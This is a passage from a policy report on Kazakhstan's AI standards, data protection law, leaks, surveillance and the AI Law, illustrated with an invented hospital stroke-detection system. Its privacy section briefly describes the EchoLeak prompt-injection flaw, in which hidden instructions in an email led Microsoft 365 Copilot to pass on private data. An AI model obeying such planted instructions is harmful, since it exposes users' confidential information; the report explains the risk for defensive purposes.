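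2. Identification. Staff record what is of value, such as the scans, the hospital's reputation and the patients' health and privacy. They then look for sources of risk, events that could follow, existing safeguards and likely consequences. Incident reports from similar systems, field trials and interviews with experts can all help. ISO/IEC also wants particular attention to differences between the groups that benefit and the groups that suffer harm.
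3. Analysis. Staff estimate how serious and how likely each event is. They assess the effects on the organisation, on individuals and on society separately, because a missed stroke may mean a lawsuit for the hospital but paralysis for the patient. They can express likelihood in words or numbers. ISO/IEC advises calculating it only where the result is useful, since a figure with a large error can lead to bad decisions.
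4. Evaluation. Staff compare each risk with the criteria from the first step and decide which risks need treatment.
5. Treatment. The organisation can avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely, reduce its consequences, share the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keep it. It can also take more risk to pursue an opportunity. If no treatment reduces the harm enough, it weighs the remaining risk against the benefits.
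6. Monitoring and review. Staff check whether the treatments work and whether the risks have changed. An annex links this to the AI life cycle, with fresh assessments during development, deployment and use, and again at retirement.
7. Records. The organisation documents the system, its intended use, the method of assessment, who carried it out and when. It also keeps collecting information once the system is in use, including public information about similar products. If another hospital reports that its stroke system fails on a certain scanner, our hospital should reopen its own assessment.

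### Where the risks of AI come from

Most of these steps would apply equally well to a new X-ray machine. The advice specific to AI is mainly in an annex to ISO/IEC 23894 that lists sources of risk in seven groups. ISO/IEC doesn't present the list as complete, but an organisation can use it to start its first assessment.

Data quality is the most obvious source of risk, because faults in the training data are hard to find afterwards. If most of the stroke system's training scans came from large city hospitals with new equipment, it may do worse on scans from an old machine in a district hospital. The overall test score could fail to show this if the test scans came from the same city hospitals.

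Drift is a related problem. A hospital's scans can gradually become unlike the training scans, for instance because the hospital replaces its equipment or starts treating older patients, and the model's answers get worse even though the model hasn't changed. The annex, however, uses the word "drift" only for a hardware fault in oscillators. It does cover unrepresentative data, and it warns that systems that keep learning in use may change their behaviour in unintended ways. A hospital that worked only from the headings could miss the risk that a fixed model gets worse as the scans change.

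Opacity makes both problems harder to detect. Developers often can't explain why a deep-learning model gave a particular answer, even when they can inspect the whole model. A doctor may see a marked region on the scan without learning why the system marked it. A correct answer in testing also doesn't prove that the system will be right on the next scan. AZSTAND's text adds that too much openness can put privacy, security and trade secrets at risk.

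The degree of automation matters most when a system hands a decision to a person, who may have too little time or may not be paying attention. A rule that only doctors may diagnose reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a tired doctor who has seen the system give the right answer two hundred times may not look closely at the next scan.

Organisations also put systems to new uses. ISO/IEC gives the example of software that recognises faces in social media photos and is then used to look for crime suspects in surveillance footage, where errors matter much more. The hospital could make the same mistake by running its stroke system on every brain scan. Suppose the system detects 95% of strokes and gives a false alarm for 10% of patients without one. Among 1,000 emergency patients of whom 300 have had a stroke, it raises 285 correct alarms and 70 false ones. Among 1,000 routine patients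 of whom 20 have had a stroke, it raises 19 correct alarms and 98 false ones. With the same software, four in five alarms are correct in the emergency department, but only about one in six in routine use.

### A risk register for the hospital

A risk register is a table of risks and what the organisation does about them. Our hospital rates likelihood from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 5 (every month) and harm from 1 (a short delay) to 5 (death or permanent disability), then multiplies the two ratings to get a score. It accepts scores up to 8 and refers any risk that stays above 8 after risk treatment to the board. ISO/IEC 23894 does not prescribe these scales or this limit.

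| Risk (all numbers invented) | Likelihood × harm | Treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses an ischaemic stroke and the doctor trusts it | 4 × 5 = 20 | The doctor reads every scan before seeing the system's answer | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| A new scanner makes images unlike the training scans, and accuracy falls | 3 × 4 = 12 | Staff test the system on local scans before using the new scanner | 1 × 4 = 4 |
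| The connection to the supplier's server fails while doctors wait for a result | 4 × 3 = 12 | Doctors go ahead without the system after three minutes | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| False alarms take doctors away from other patients | 5 × 2 = 10 | The supplier makes the system less sensitive | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| The supplier stops maintaining the system | 2 × 3 = 6 | None; the hospital keeps the risk | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Only the risk of a missed stroke remains above the limit, so the board has to weigh it against the system's benefits. The main benefit is speed, and requiring a doctor to read the scan first reduces it. ISO 31000 covers good effects as well as bad ones, so a complete register would also record that loss.

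The treatments also affect each other. A less sensitive system raises fewer false alarms but misses more strokes, so the fourth treatment makes the first risk worse. ISO 31000 tells organisations to consider how risks combine, but ISO/IEC 23894 adds no guidance on this for AI. This is an unfortunate gap, because anyone who sets up a detection system has to make this trade-off.

Multiplying the scores can also give very different harms the same rating. The false alarms score 10 before treatment and the missed stroke scores 10 after treatment, though few people would consider a monthly nuisance as bad as an occasional death. The hospital could add a separate rule for fatal risks, but it would have to come up with that rule itself.

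### ISO/IEC 38507: what the board answers for

*Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (ISO/IEC 38507, 2022) gives guidance to an organisation's governing body, meaning a company's board or whoever fills that role in a public agency. It applies to organisations of any size, including government entities.

The governing body decides what the organisation uses AI for and how much risk it is willing to take, which the standard calls its risk appetite. Managers choose the product. In our example, the board decides whether AI may take part in emergency diagnosis and on what conditions, while the head of radiology compares suppliers. Board members should learn enough about AI in general to give sensible instructions. They should also be willing to change or abandon a project, which may be difficult once the hospital has announced it.

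Once the system is in use, the board gives direction through policies and budgets, oversees how managers carry them out, evaluates the results, and reports them to stakeholders. For the stroke system, this might mean counting missed strokes every three months and publishing a summary once a year. ISO/IEC also suggests, without requiring, more frequent reviews of technology, attention to staff concerns, and subcommittees on risk or ethics. A small clinic could hardly manage all of these.

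The governing body can't delegate its accountability. It answers for decisions made with AI as well as those people make alone, and its members may face penalties, removal or legal action if poor training or supervision allowed something to go wrong. ISO/IEC tells them to take responsibility themselves instead of assigning it to the system, and warns against treating AI as if it had human judgement. The hospital's board could not defend itself by blaming the software for a missed stroke, or by pointing to the doctor's signature on the diagnosis if the hospital had never taught its doctors when the software tends to fail.

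ISO/IEC acknowledges that much of this would apply to any technology. It says AI differs because AI systems can automate decisions, solve problems from data without explicit rules, and adapt to changes in ways nobody programmed. Existing instructions may therefore stop working. For example, a bank employee who reads "defer credit repayment until after the holidays" knows what to do, but an AI system may need exact dates.

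ISO/IEC considers a system's move from presenting options to acting on them especially important for boards. The stroke system presents an option when it marks a suspicious region on a scan. If it moves the patient to the front of the queue, it has acted, and another patient waits longer. A software update could introduce that change without the board knowing, so the board should probably require managers to report any new automatic action before they switch it on.

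### ISO/IEC 24668: how well an organisation handles data

ISO/IEC 24668, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Process management framework for big data analytics* (2022), covers the organisation's routine work with data. Big data means datasets too large, varied or fast-changing for ordinary methods. The framework has 19 processes in five groups, and the last column of the table below applies them to the invented hospital.

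| Group | Processes | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and stakeholders | Policy; responsibilities; alignment with objectives; change management; data-driven culture | Managers state what the stroke system is for and prepare doctors for it |
| Competence | Workforce planning; training; knowledge of the field; renewal of skills | Radiologists work with data specialists |
| Data management | Identification; quality; governance; infrastructure | Staff know which scanner made each scan and who can correct a wrong label |
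| Analytics development | Planning; choice of methods; success criteria; risk identification | The hospital sets a target for missed strokes and checks the training scans for bias |
| Technology integration | Data integration; systems integration | Scans reach the system securely, and results reach the doctor |

Each process has a purpose and a list of outcomes that an assessor can observe. On data governance, ISO/IEC notes that many organisations put the IT department in charge of data because it runs the computers, although IT is rarely the real owner. The owner is usually whoever can answer questions about the data and judge whether they are valid. For brain scans, that would be the radiologists. The text also mentions the population stability index, which measures how far new data differ from older data. The hospital could use it to look for the drift that the risk annex barely covers.

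An assessor judges a process by the activities that people carry out consistently and the documents or records that result. For data quality, the activity might be comparing the labels on old scans with the patients' final diagnoses, and the record would be a list of corrections. The assessor must keep the evidence for each rating.

The process then receives a capability level from 0 to 5, on a scale that follows ISO/IEC 33020, a general standard for rating processes. At level 0 the process doesn't achieve its purpose, and at level 1 it does. At level 2 someone also plans and checks the work, and at level 3 the organisation has one defined way of doing it. At level 4 staff use measurements to control the process, and at level 5 they keep improving it to meet new goals. If one radiologist corrects the labels in her spare time, the hospital's process may be at level 1, and it could fall to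 level 0 when she leaves.

Because the levels apply to individual processes, the hospital gets a profile instead of a single maturity grade. It might be at level 3 for data quality and level 1 for training. *Process Management Framework* (Banerjee, 2022), a presentation of the standard, explains that the next step is to draw up actions that close the gaps. Banerjee considered the resulting plan for introducing AI more important than the levels.

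The framework has two weaknesses for a hospital. First, a high level describes the work and not the result, so a hospital with excellent data management could still own a system that misses too many strokes. Second, the text seems to be written for companies. Its list of expected benefits includes higher sales and competitive advantage, and it recommends rewarding and publicising "quick wins". Managers will notice a quick win such as a shorter wait for scan results within a week, but missed strokes take longer to discover. A hospital that rewards only the visible success may therefore learn about them late. ISO/IEC doesn't oblige anyone to implement the processes, so the hospital can leave out any that don't suit it.

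### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

None of the three texts sets a maximum acceptable risk or a minimum test score. ISO/IEC 23894 leaves the criteria to the organisation, and its clause on evaluation, where a limit could have appeared, is a single sentence referring to ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 24668 includes a process for setting success criteria, such as accuracy, but the organisation chooses the figure. Under ISO/IEC 38507, the governing body is responsible for the risk appetite.

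The standard-setters' reason is that one text has to serve every kind of organisation. ISO/IEC writes that any organisation can adapt the risk guidance to its context, and ISO 31000 has a principle that risk management should be proportionate to that context. *Governance of AI by organisations*, by the law firm CMS, gives a related reason for the governance standard. It says that views on the ethics of AI vary with a country's economic and cultural background, so the standard-setters saw a need for a framework to establish trust in management.

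This is a good reason, and the difficulty arises within a single hospital as well as between, say, hospitals and music apps. Suppose our hospital tests the stroke system on scans from 100 of its own stroke patients and the system detects 94. It would be a clear improvement at night, when the junior doctors on duty would detect 80. During the day, specialists would detect 97 and might do worse if they came to rely on the system. A single required score would be wrong for one of the two shifts. With only 100 scans, the test also can't settle much, because the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%.

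The drawback of this freedom is that the organisation that gains from the system also decides how much harm is tolerable. A hospital with a limit of 12 instead of 8 would have accepted the missed strokes in the register without asking its board, and still followed the standard. Patients could not easily find out. ISO/IEC suggests that organisations consider public statements about their commitment to managing AI risk, but it doesn't ask them to publish their limits. The records need only show whether the organisation released the assessment.

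Firm limits would have to come from more specialised rules. For safety, ISO/IEC 23894 refers readers to the standards for particular fields, such as machinery, transport and medical devices. Legislation can also set limits, and a healthcare bill now before Kazakhstan's parliament would add safety requirements for medical AI. Following the general standard wouldn't excuse a hospital from any of these. BSI warns in the British edition that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

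## How far do the standards protect users' data?

The standards probably do little to protect users' data on their own. The ministry announced that one of the seven deals with privacy, but its privacy passage is most likely a recommendation. The duties a state body can enforce are in the personal data law, which Kazakhstan tightened considerably in 2026, and in a few articles of the AI Law.

### The passage on privacy

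The ministry's announcement on gov.kz has two sentences on the subject. It says one standard "specifically notes the need to protect user privacy". The ministry takes this to mean securing the data a system uses in training and operation, preventing unauthorised access, and making sure the AI doesn't accidentally disclose personal information. The ministry doesn't name the standard or quote it.

Kazinform's article describes ISO/IEC 5339 and then attributes the privacy passage to "another standard", which seems to rule out ISO/IEC 5339, the only text with a public number. The best remaining guess is ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on risk. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists privacy and security as two of the eleven objectives that organisations should consider under the standard.

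If that guess is right, a company could ignore the passage without failing an audit. That would change if one of the two unidentified standards is ISO/IEC 42001, the requirements standard.

A standard specifically on privacy in AI would have been more useful, but ISO and IEC had none ready. ISO/IEC 27091, on building privacy controls into AI systems, was still a draft in January 2026, according to the reference site ISO27001security. The ISO/IEC project *Artificial Intelligence — Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning* entered the work programme only in February 2026.

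### How personal data gets out

Suppose that the invented hospital from the risk register adds a chatbot that answers staff questions about patients.

The most familiar danger is that an intruder uses an unprotected server or a stolen password to copy the hospital's files. AI makes this somewhat worse because it creates more copies of the data. The hospital now has a training set, a test set and a log of everything staff typed into the chatbot, as well as the original records. Encryption makes a copied file useless to an intruder who doesn't have the key.

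Excessive access rights can expose the same records without any break-in. A chatbot like this one usually relies on a search program, which finds passages in the patient records that match the question and passes them to the model to use in its answer. If the search program can open every record in the hospital, a receptionist who asks about her neighbour may receive a diagnosis from a file she couldn't open herself. The hospital can prevent this by applying the receptionist's access rights to the search. Instructing the model to keep records confidential is a weaker defence, because users can often get a model to violate its instructions.

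Outsiders can exploit this kind of access too. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's emails and files. An attacker could get Copilot to pass on private data by sending the user an email with hidden instructions, even if the user didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

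A model can also repeat personal details from its training data. A language model learns to predict text, so if a patient's phone number often follows their name in that data, the model may memorise the number and output it when someone types the name. Deleting the patient's record from the database after training doesn't change the model.

Google tested a defence against memorisation in 2025 with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. During training, the developers limited how much any one stretch of text could change the model and added random noise to the changes. This method, called differential privacy, mathematically guarantees that any given result of training is at most e^ε times as likely with a particular stretch of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in the data as without it, apart from a very small extra probability. Google used an ε of 2, so the factor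 is about 7.4.

VaultGemma did well in practice, though its guarantee sounds loose. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, checked whether it continued with the next 50, and detected no memorised passages. However, the privacy protection reduced the model's quality to roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers each stretch of text separately, so the model could still reveal a phone number that appears in hundreds of documents. Nor does it protect our receptionist's neighbour, whose record reaches the model through the search program.

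### The four data-security standards

In 2025 the Committee approved four other standards that cover the first of these dangers in much more detail than the AI set appears to. Two are about encryption. ST RK 4009-2025 describes a block cipher, which scrambles data in fixed-size pieces using a secret key, and ST RK 1073-2025 sets requirements for encryption tools throughout their life cycle. The other two are parts of ISO/IEC 15408, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Part 4 gives a framework for specifying evaluation methods, and Part 5 contains ready-made packages of security requirements.

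Compliance with the cipher standards is easier to check than compliance with guidance on AI. Two correct programs for the same cipher must produce the same output from the same data and key. A laboratory can therefore check a program by comparing its output with that of a correct one, but no comparable test exists for whether a company has taken privacy into account.

The two encryption standards may also become compulsory. According to a post on the website of the technology park Astana Hub, the Committee's chair approved them on 25 September 2025. The post's author, who sees a market opening for Kazakh suppliers, expects the regulator to require certified tools within a year or two, and probably the national cipher as well. The announcement on gov.kz presents independence from foreign encryption as a main purpose of the standards. A drawback of this independence is that outside cryptographers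 have probably examined a new national cipher far less than the established international ones.

Encryption wouldn't solve the hospital's other problems, because the search program and employees with valid passwords have to read the records in decrypted form.

### What the law requires

Kazakhstan's 2013 personal data law normally requires an organisation to get a person's consent to collect and process their data, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice. The consent must state which data the organisation will collect, how long the consent lasts, and whether the data will go to third parties or abroad. The organisation must also keep to specific purposes it set in advance. A hospital that collected brain scans for treatment therefore can't assume that it may train a model on them.

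Schneider Group's *Important Changes in the Legislation of Kazakhstan* describes an order with detailed security rules, in force since 6 January 2026. It requires logs of user actions, encrypted storage, and means of identifying users, including biometric authentication for databases with more than 100,000 personal records. A new version of the order followed on 12 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026). For data with restricted access, organisations must also be able to block a record at the person's request and must report unlawful access to the authorities.

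On 24 June 2026 the president signed broader amendments, most of which took effect in late August. Several of them matter for AI:

- Publishing personal data doesn't automatically count as consent to its further use, Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) explains. Developers who gather training text from social networks can't rely on the fact that people posted it themselves.
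- A picture of a face is now a legal identifier, as is the numerical template that a recognition system makes from it. Data derived from the template also count if someone could convert them back to the original.
- Organisations may not take decisions solely on the basis of automated processing, and people can object to such processing. This ban probably has exceptions, because the Digital Code, a separate law in force since July 2026, allows fully automated decisions where legislation or an agreement permits them. It gives people the right to an explanation and, if the decision may affect their rights, to a human review.
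- Masking, which replaces part of the real data, and hashing, which converts data into a string of fixed length, are now compulsory methods of protection.

The amendments also classify organisations by the number of people whose data they hold. Organisations holding data on up to 10,000 people are small, those holding data on 500,000 or more are large, and the rest are medium. Holding restricted data, such as health or biometric information, moves an organisation up one class. For example, an organisation that held the scans of all 23,500 patients whom Cerebra had analysed would be classed as large instead of medium, because the scans are health data. It would then have to notify the AI ministry when it starts and stops processing them, which small and medium organisations do not have to do.

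Deletion is harder to apply to AI. The Digital Code gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a deputy minister has said that service providers must comply within 15 days. According to a review of the amendments on Astana Hub, deletion now means removing data from a "digital object" so that it cannot be recovered. The hospital can delete a database entry this way in a few minutes. If its model has memorised the entry, the hospital may have to retrain the model to remove it, and it is unclear whether the law requires that.

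### What the AI Law adds

Article 10 of the AI Law makes compliance with data protection a condition for using AI. Its requirements are similar to those in the ministry's privacy passage, but they are binding. It requires measures to protect the personal data that AI systems process and to prevent third parties from accessing it. It also prohibits unauthorised "dissemination" of personal data. That word could cover a chatbot revealing a phone number, although the article doesn't mention accidental disclosure by a model.

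Article 16 gives users the right to protect their personal data and to have the owner of a system explain results that affect their rights. They can also ask which data a decision was based on, and can refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires them to. The right to ask about data applies only to the extent set out in the user agreement, which the owner normally writes. That right also belongs to "users", so a patient whose scan a doctor feeds into a system may not have it.

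Article 17(3) bans several kinds of AI system, including any that collects or processes personal data in violation of the personal data law. An owner who discovers such a risk has to act immediately, shutting the system down if necessary. A company that trained a model on unlawfully collected records could therefore lose the use of the model as well as pay a fine. But this ban does not cover any collection or processing that the personal data law permits.

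### Who enforces it?

The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development is the competent authority for personal data, and its Information Security Committee investigates leaks. The AI Law leaves penalties to other laws.

Fines for mishandling personal data can now reach 2,000 monthly calculation indices, the unit Kazakh law uses for fines, according to *За массовые утечки данных казахстанцев могут ввести еще более жесткие наказания* (2026) in the Kostanay newspaper Наша Газета. The limit for breaking cybersecurity rules is 1,000. At the 2026 rate of 4,325 tenge per index, the higher limit is about 8.7 million tenge, or some $19,000, which would hurt a small clinic but have little effect on a large bank. Tengrinews' *Protection of Kazakhstanis’ personal data* describes plans to raise fines to 5,000 indices and to make the mass dissemination of personal data a crime. In August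 2026 the ministry was still considering heavier penalties for mass leaks.

Enforcement has increased, at least for lesser offences. More than four times as many people faced administrative penalties over personal data in the first seven months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. Registered crimes fell from 172 to 90, and courts convicted 58 people. The fall may mean that fewer crimes were committed or that fewer were detected. In September police had three criminal cases open over spreading personal data and had arrested three people, according to Караван's *Утечки данных в Казахстане* (2026).

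Inspectors found mostly basic failures. Время reported in August 2026 that organisations lacked people's consent, had no list of who might see the data, and collected more than they needed. Some had no encryption, antivirus software or second login step. The ministry attributes a significant share of incidents to human error and poor procedure, such as employees lending out their accounts, rather than to sophisticated hacking. An organisation that doesn't know who has access to its database is unlikely to control what its chatbot can search.

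### The leaks

Five recent cases give some idea of how well Kazakhstan protects personal data. The details come from *Data Leaks* (The Times of Central Asia) and *Kazakhstan Data Leak Claims Involving 16.6 Million People Under Investigation* (Pokidaev, 2026).

| Reported | Alleged source and size | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zaimer.kz, a microfinance lender; more than 2 million customers | The State Technical Service identified the leak itself |
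| June 2025 | Publicly accessible sources; about 16 million records | Thieves took most of the data in 2022, possibly with valid logins |
| July 2026 | Daryn.online, an educational platform; 4.2 million records | The platform had just over 90,000 records, but the company broke data protection rules and received a fine |
| August 2026 | eGov, the state services portal; 15 million residents | The files did not come from eGov |
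| November 2026 | The Supreme Court; 16.6 million citizens | Investigation under way |

Both the sellers' claims and the official reassurances in the table are open to doubt. The Daryn.online figure was more than forty times the number of records on the platform, and the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, has pointed out that sellers sometimes offer files unrelated to the supposed source. But the ministry that cleared eGov is also responsible for digital government, and even if the files didn't come from eGov, the personal details in them could still have been real.

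The 2025 leak is the most serious case that officials have confirmed. It involved names, identification numbers, addresses and telephone numbers, and the criminal investigation was still open in April 2026. If the thieves did use valid logins, stronger encryption would not have stopped them, though tighter access rights and monitored logs might have.

The seller in the Supreme Court case is asking $50,000 for 507 million records. That price is well over twice the maximum fine for mishandling personal data. The Judicial Administration replied that the court portal had passed the required security checks. Even sound checks can't rule out a leak, especially one through a legitimate account. Madiyev said the officials responsible could face fines for security violations even if investigators don't confirm a leak.

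No published account links a leak to an AI system, and most of the 2025 data was stolen about three years before the AI standards. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about the standards, but better evidence about the databases that Kazakh organisations will use to train and run AI.

### Cameras and face recognition

The state is one of the largest users of AI on personal data. Its "Safe City" platform recognises faces and vehicles, analyses behaviour in public places, and sends the results to police control centres. Kazakhstan had about 1.4 million surveillance cameras in late 2024, at least 19,000 of them with AI functions, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Prisons have another 39,500 cameras with AI analytics.

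The government defends the platform as a public safety measure. Officials credit it with finding more than 500 wanted people between June 2024 and June 2025. During the 2024 World Nomad Games in Astana, it helped police arrest 76 wanted people and find missing people. These figures don't show how accurate the system is, because they leave out people whom police stopped after a false match.

Civil society organisations object that the platform threatens privacy and freedom of religion. To make the cameras more effective, Kazakhstan banned clothing that interferes with face recognition in public places, with exceptions for medical and professional reasons but not religious ones. Critics also accuse law enforcement agencies of using Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones, against activists and journalists without meaningful consent or effective court supervision.

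Authorities can also use existing cameras for new purposes. The state introduced Sergek, a separate camera network in Astana, Almaty and Shymkent, mainly to manage traffic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities used it to check whether drivers had left their usual routes in breach of movement restrictions.

The personal data law offers little protection here. Article 9 lets law enforcement agencies and courts process personal data without consent, and the law doesn't apply to intelligence work or to "operational and search activity", which includes covert police work. Because the AI Law bans only data collection that breaks the personal data law, its ban doesn't cover cameras that operate under these exemptions. The Digital Code requires a legal basis for biometric identification, but the state can create one by passing legislation.

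The ministry's privacy passage would help people filmed by face-recognition cameras even less, because it refers to "user privacy", and the user of such a camera is the police officer watching the screen.

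## Does anyone have to follow the standards?

The standards are probably not mandatory for now. Under Kazakhstan's standardisation law, national standards are voluntary unless legislation makes them compulsory, and no known legal act does so for any of the seven. The AI Law imposes duties, with fines for some breaches, but none of its 31 articles names a standard. A company can still become bound by a standard through a contract or by announcing that it complies.

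### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct way to make a standard mandatory is to cite it in legislation. If a health ministry order cited a particular ST RK for managing AI risks in state hospitals, the hospitals would have to follow it. The government has done this in cybersecurity. Its 2016 requirements for information technology cited ST RK 1073-2007, the predecessor of the 2025 encryption standard, to set the level of protection for state systems.

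KazStandard keeps a Register of Standards Included in Legal Acts, where a company can check whether a standard has become compulsory in this way. This is hard to check for the AI standards because only ISO/IEC 5339 has a public number. The ministry's announcement on gov.kz refers to "uniform rules", but the ministry cites no act that would make them compulsory.

Technical regulations, by contrast, apply directly throughout the country, according to the copy of the technical regulation law on the legal website zakonpravo.kz. Each standard on a list of "interrelated" standards offers one accepted way to meet the requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the list without breaking the regulation, but the conformity assessment then has to start from a risk analysis. For example, a heater company that follows the listed standard runs the tests in it, while a competitor with an unusual design has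 to argue that the design is safe.

The Concept promised technical regulations for AI, but none is known so far. They may also be a poor fit for AI, because the standardisation law defines products as results of activity in "material and physical form". That definition covers a CT scanner with built-in AI, but hardly a chatbot on a foreign server.

Article 26 of the standardisation law, which sets out when standards are compulsory, doesn't mention contracts or public tenders, but ordinary contract law can make a standard binding in both. A hospital could require its supplier to manage risks according to ISO/IEC 23894, and a ministry could put the same condition in the technical specification of a tender. The supplier would then owe compliance only to that customer, and if it failed to comply, it would have to pay damages or lose the contract rather than pay a state fine. Because the state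 is pushing every ministry to use AI, tenders may matter more than references in legislation.

Companies can also bind themselves to a standard without meaning to. If a company voluntarily declares that its product, process or service complies with a standard, or has it voluntarily certified, the standard's requirements become compulsory for it. The same happens if the company cites the standard in labelling or documentation, so one line in a user manual could be enough.

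Such a line would have little effect with ISO/IEC 5339, though, because the standard's recommendations would remain recommendations. An inspector could perhaps ask whether the start-up had considered the questions for developers, but could hardly fail it for a poor answer. To make the rules enforceable, a ministry would have to rewrite the advice as duties in its own order, or cite a requirements standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

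The U.S. Commerce Department's *Standards for Trade*, a guide for exporters, describes safety standards as mandatory and quality standards as gradually becoming voluntary, but Article 26 makes no such distinction. The guide probably describes the older system or also uses "standards" to mean technical regulations.

### What the AI Law demands of owners

The AI Law came into force on 18 January 2026, as reported in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment*. It was the first specialised AI statute in the EAEU, according to Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*. Most duties fall on the owner or holder of a system, who begins by assigning it one of three risk levels under the state's classification rules:

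- Minimal risk: disruption or termination of the system would have minimal impact on its users.
- Medium risk: it could make users' work less efficient or cause moral harm or material damage.
- High risk: it could lead to an emergency or to significant harm to, for example, defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives.

All three definitions are based on what happens if the system is disrupted or stops. This is an odd test for AI, because a system can do great harm by giving a wrong answer while running normally. In the invented hospital's risk register, a failed server connection scored 12 and a missed stroke scored 20. If the stroke system went down, doctors would read the scans themselves, so the hospital could argue that the system is only medium risk, or even minimal. A regulator could reply that "disruption" includes wrong results, and that Article 17 opens by referring to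 the system's impact on security in general. The classification would matter because the strictest provisions apply only to high-risk systems.

The law also defines three levels of autonomy. At the low level, the system offers recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice. At the medium level, the system decides by itself, but a person can correct or cancel the decision. At the high level, correcting or cancelling the decision is ruled out or technically impossible. Cerebra is at the low level as long as only doctors make diagnoses. A program that rejects loan applications is at the medium level if a bank employee can reverse the rejection.

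AI agents are harder to classify. A bank can switch off an agent that makes payments but may be unable to recall a payment already sent. The agent's autonomy level, medium or high, then depends on whether "correction" refers to the decision or to its effects. The AI Law leaves special rules for highly autonomous systems to other laws, so an owner may not know which rules to look for.

Some functions are illegal at any level. Besides the unlawful processing of personal data, Article 17 bans:

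- manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour;
- the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability to cause harm;
- the rating of people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics;
- the use of biometric data to infer race, politics or religion for purposes of discrimination;
- the detection of emotions without consent;
- the production of results that other laws prohibit.

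The bans on social rating and emotion detection do not apply where other laws make an exception. Parliament could therefore permit either practice for border control, for example.

Article 18 describes risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's life cycle. The owner identifies known and predictable risks, assesses them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, takes targeted measures, and updates the assessment at least once a year. The article exempts no one, so even the owner of a minimal-risk system seems to need a yearly review. Owners must also keep documentation from a list that the AI ministry approves, in proportion to the system's impact.

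The Senate made one of these duties stricter. The lower house had only required owners who found a risk of the banned practices to minimise the damage, and senators added a duty to prevent it, according to the Senate's transcript of 23 October 2025.

The penalties cover only some of the duties. Kinstellar's *The Year Of Digitalisation And AI In Kazakhstan* (2026) describes two offences: failing to tell users about synthetic content that may mislead them, and failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system when this results in harm, such as damage to health or discrimination. Fines run from 15 to 200 monthly calculation indices, or about 65,000 to 865,000 tenge ($140 to $1,900). The upper limit is a tenth of the maximum fine for mishandling personal data. The system can also be suspended or banned, which most companies would probably fear more than a fine.

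An owner who never assesses the risks of a medium-risk system therefore breaks Article 18 without committing either offence. Owners classify their own systems and have a clear reason to avoid the high-risk label.

### Audits and lists of trusted systems

Under Article 19, the state body for each sector publishes a list of trusted high-risk systems, to build trust and spread good practice. Owners who apply to join the list must have their system audited. The auditor follows the ordinary rules for information systems and also checks whether the training data were of good quality and lawfully used, and whether the system has any banned function.

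The AI Law requires an audit from owners who apply to have a high-risk system listed, but Article 19 does not oblige owners to apply. A high-risk system can apparently operate without an audit or a place on the list, unless rules for its sector require one. CADE's *Kazakhstan introduces audit requirement for high-risk AI systems*, which reports that new rules set out how the lists work, has a title that could suggest every high-risk system needs an audit. Unicase's *AI Regulation And The Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence In Kazakhstan* (2026) likewise describes such systems as "subject to sectoral audits".

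For information security, the law treats high-risk systems like state systems only if they belong to critical infrastructure or are intended to create state information resources. The Astana Times omits these conditions and writes that high-risk systems are treated like state systems.

The lists could still put pressure on companies to get audited. If hospitals bought only from the health ministry's list, developers would need an audit to sell to them. The auditor would need some measure of "quality" for training data, and ISO/IEC 24668 could supply part of it, since it describes how to rate an organisation's data processes. The AI Law doesn't require auditors to use it or any other standard.

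### Did the 2026 legislation add a link?

The amendments of 24 June 2026 (law No. 326-VIII) change two provisions of the AI Law: the definition of an AI system and the AI ministry's power to set criteria for recognising one. Both contain the term "informatisation object", which the English translation renders as "information technology object". The newer legislation on data uses the term "digital objects", so the change is probably in terminology.

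Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, a member of the lower house who worked on the bill, explained the purpose of the old term to the Senate. Lawmakers treated AI itself as something new that might one day exist even in biological media, but they defined an AI *system* as an informatisation object so that it would fit into the existing regulation of information technology. As a result, standards can become binding on AI systems indirectly. If the security rules for an important state system cite an encryption standard, an AI system of the same class may have to follow that standard too, even though the encryption standard isn't one of the seven.

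Kinstellar explains that the Digital Code's rules on fully automated decisions also forbid discrimination and give people a right to know that an algorithm was used. Neither Kinstellar nor Unicase mentions a national AI standard in its account of the Code.

*The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence* (Rustembekova and Zhagalov, 2026) calls Kazakhstan's legal regime for AI transitional. References to the standards may therefore be added later, most plausibly in the AI ministry's list of documentation or in the rules for individual sectors.

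### Where the standards could help

An owner can still use the standards as a guide to meeting the AI Law. The table pairs the main duties with the standards that seem most useful. Of these, only ISO/IEC 5339 is confirmed as one of the seven.

| Duty (article of the AI Law) | Standard that could help | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks continuously and update them at least yearly (18) | ISO/IEC 23894 | Well; the yearly deadline comes from the law |
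| Assign a risk level and a level of autonomy (17) | None | The law has its own categories |
| Keep control at every stage of the life cycle, according to one's role (8) | ISO/IEC 22989 and 5339 | Partly; they describe stages and roles |
| Protect the system from unauthorised access and failures (15) | ST RK 1073-2025; ISO/IEC 15408 | Partly; they cover security but not the reliability of answers |
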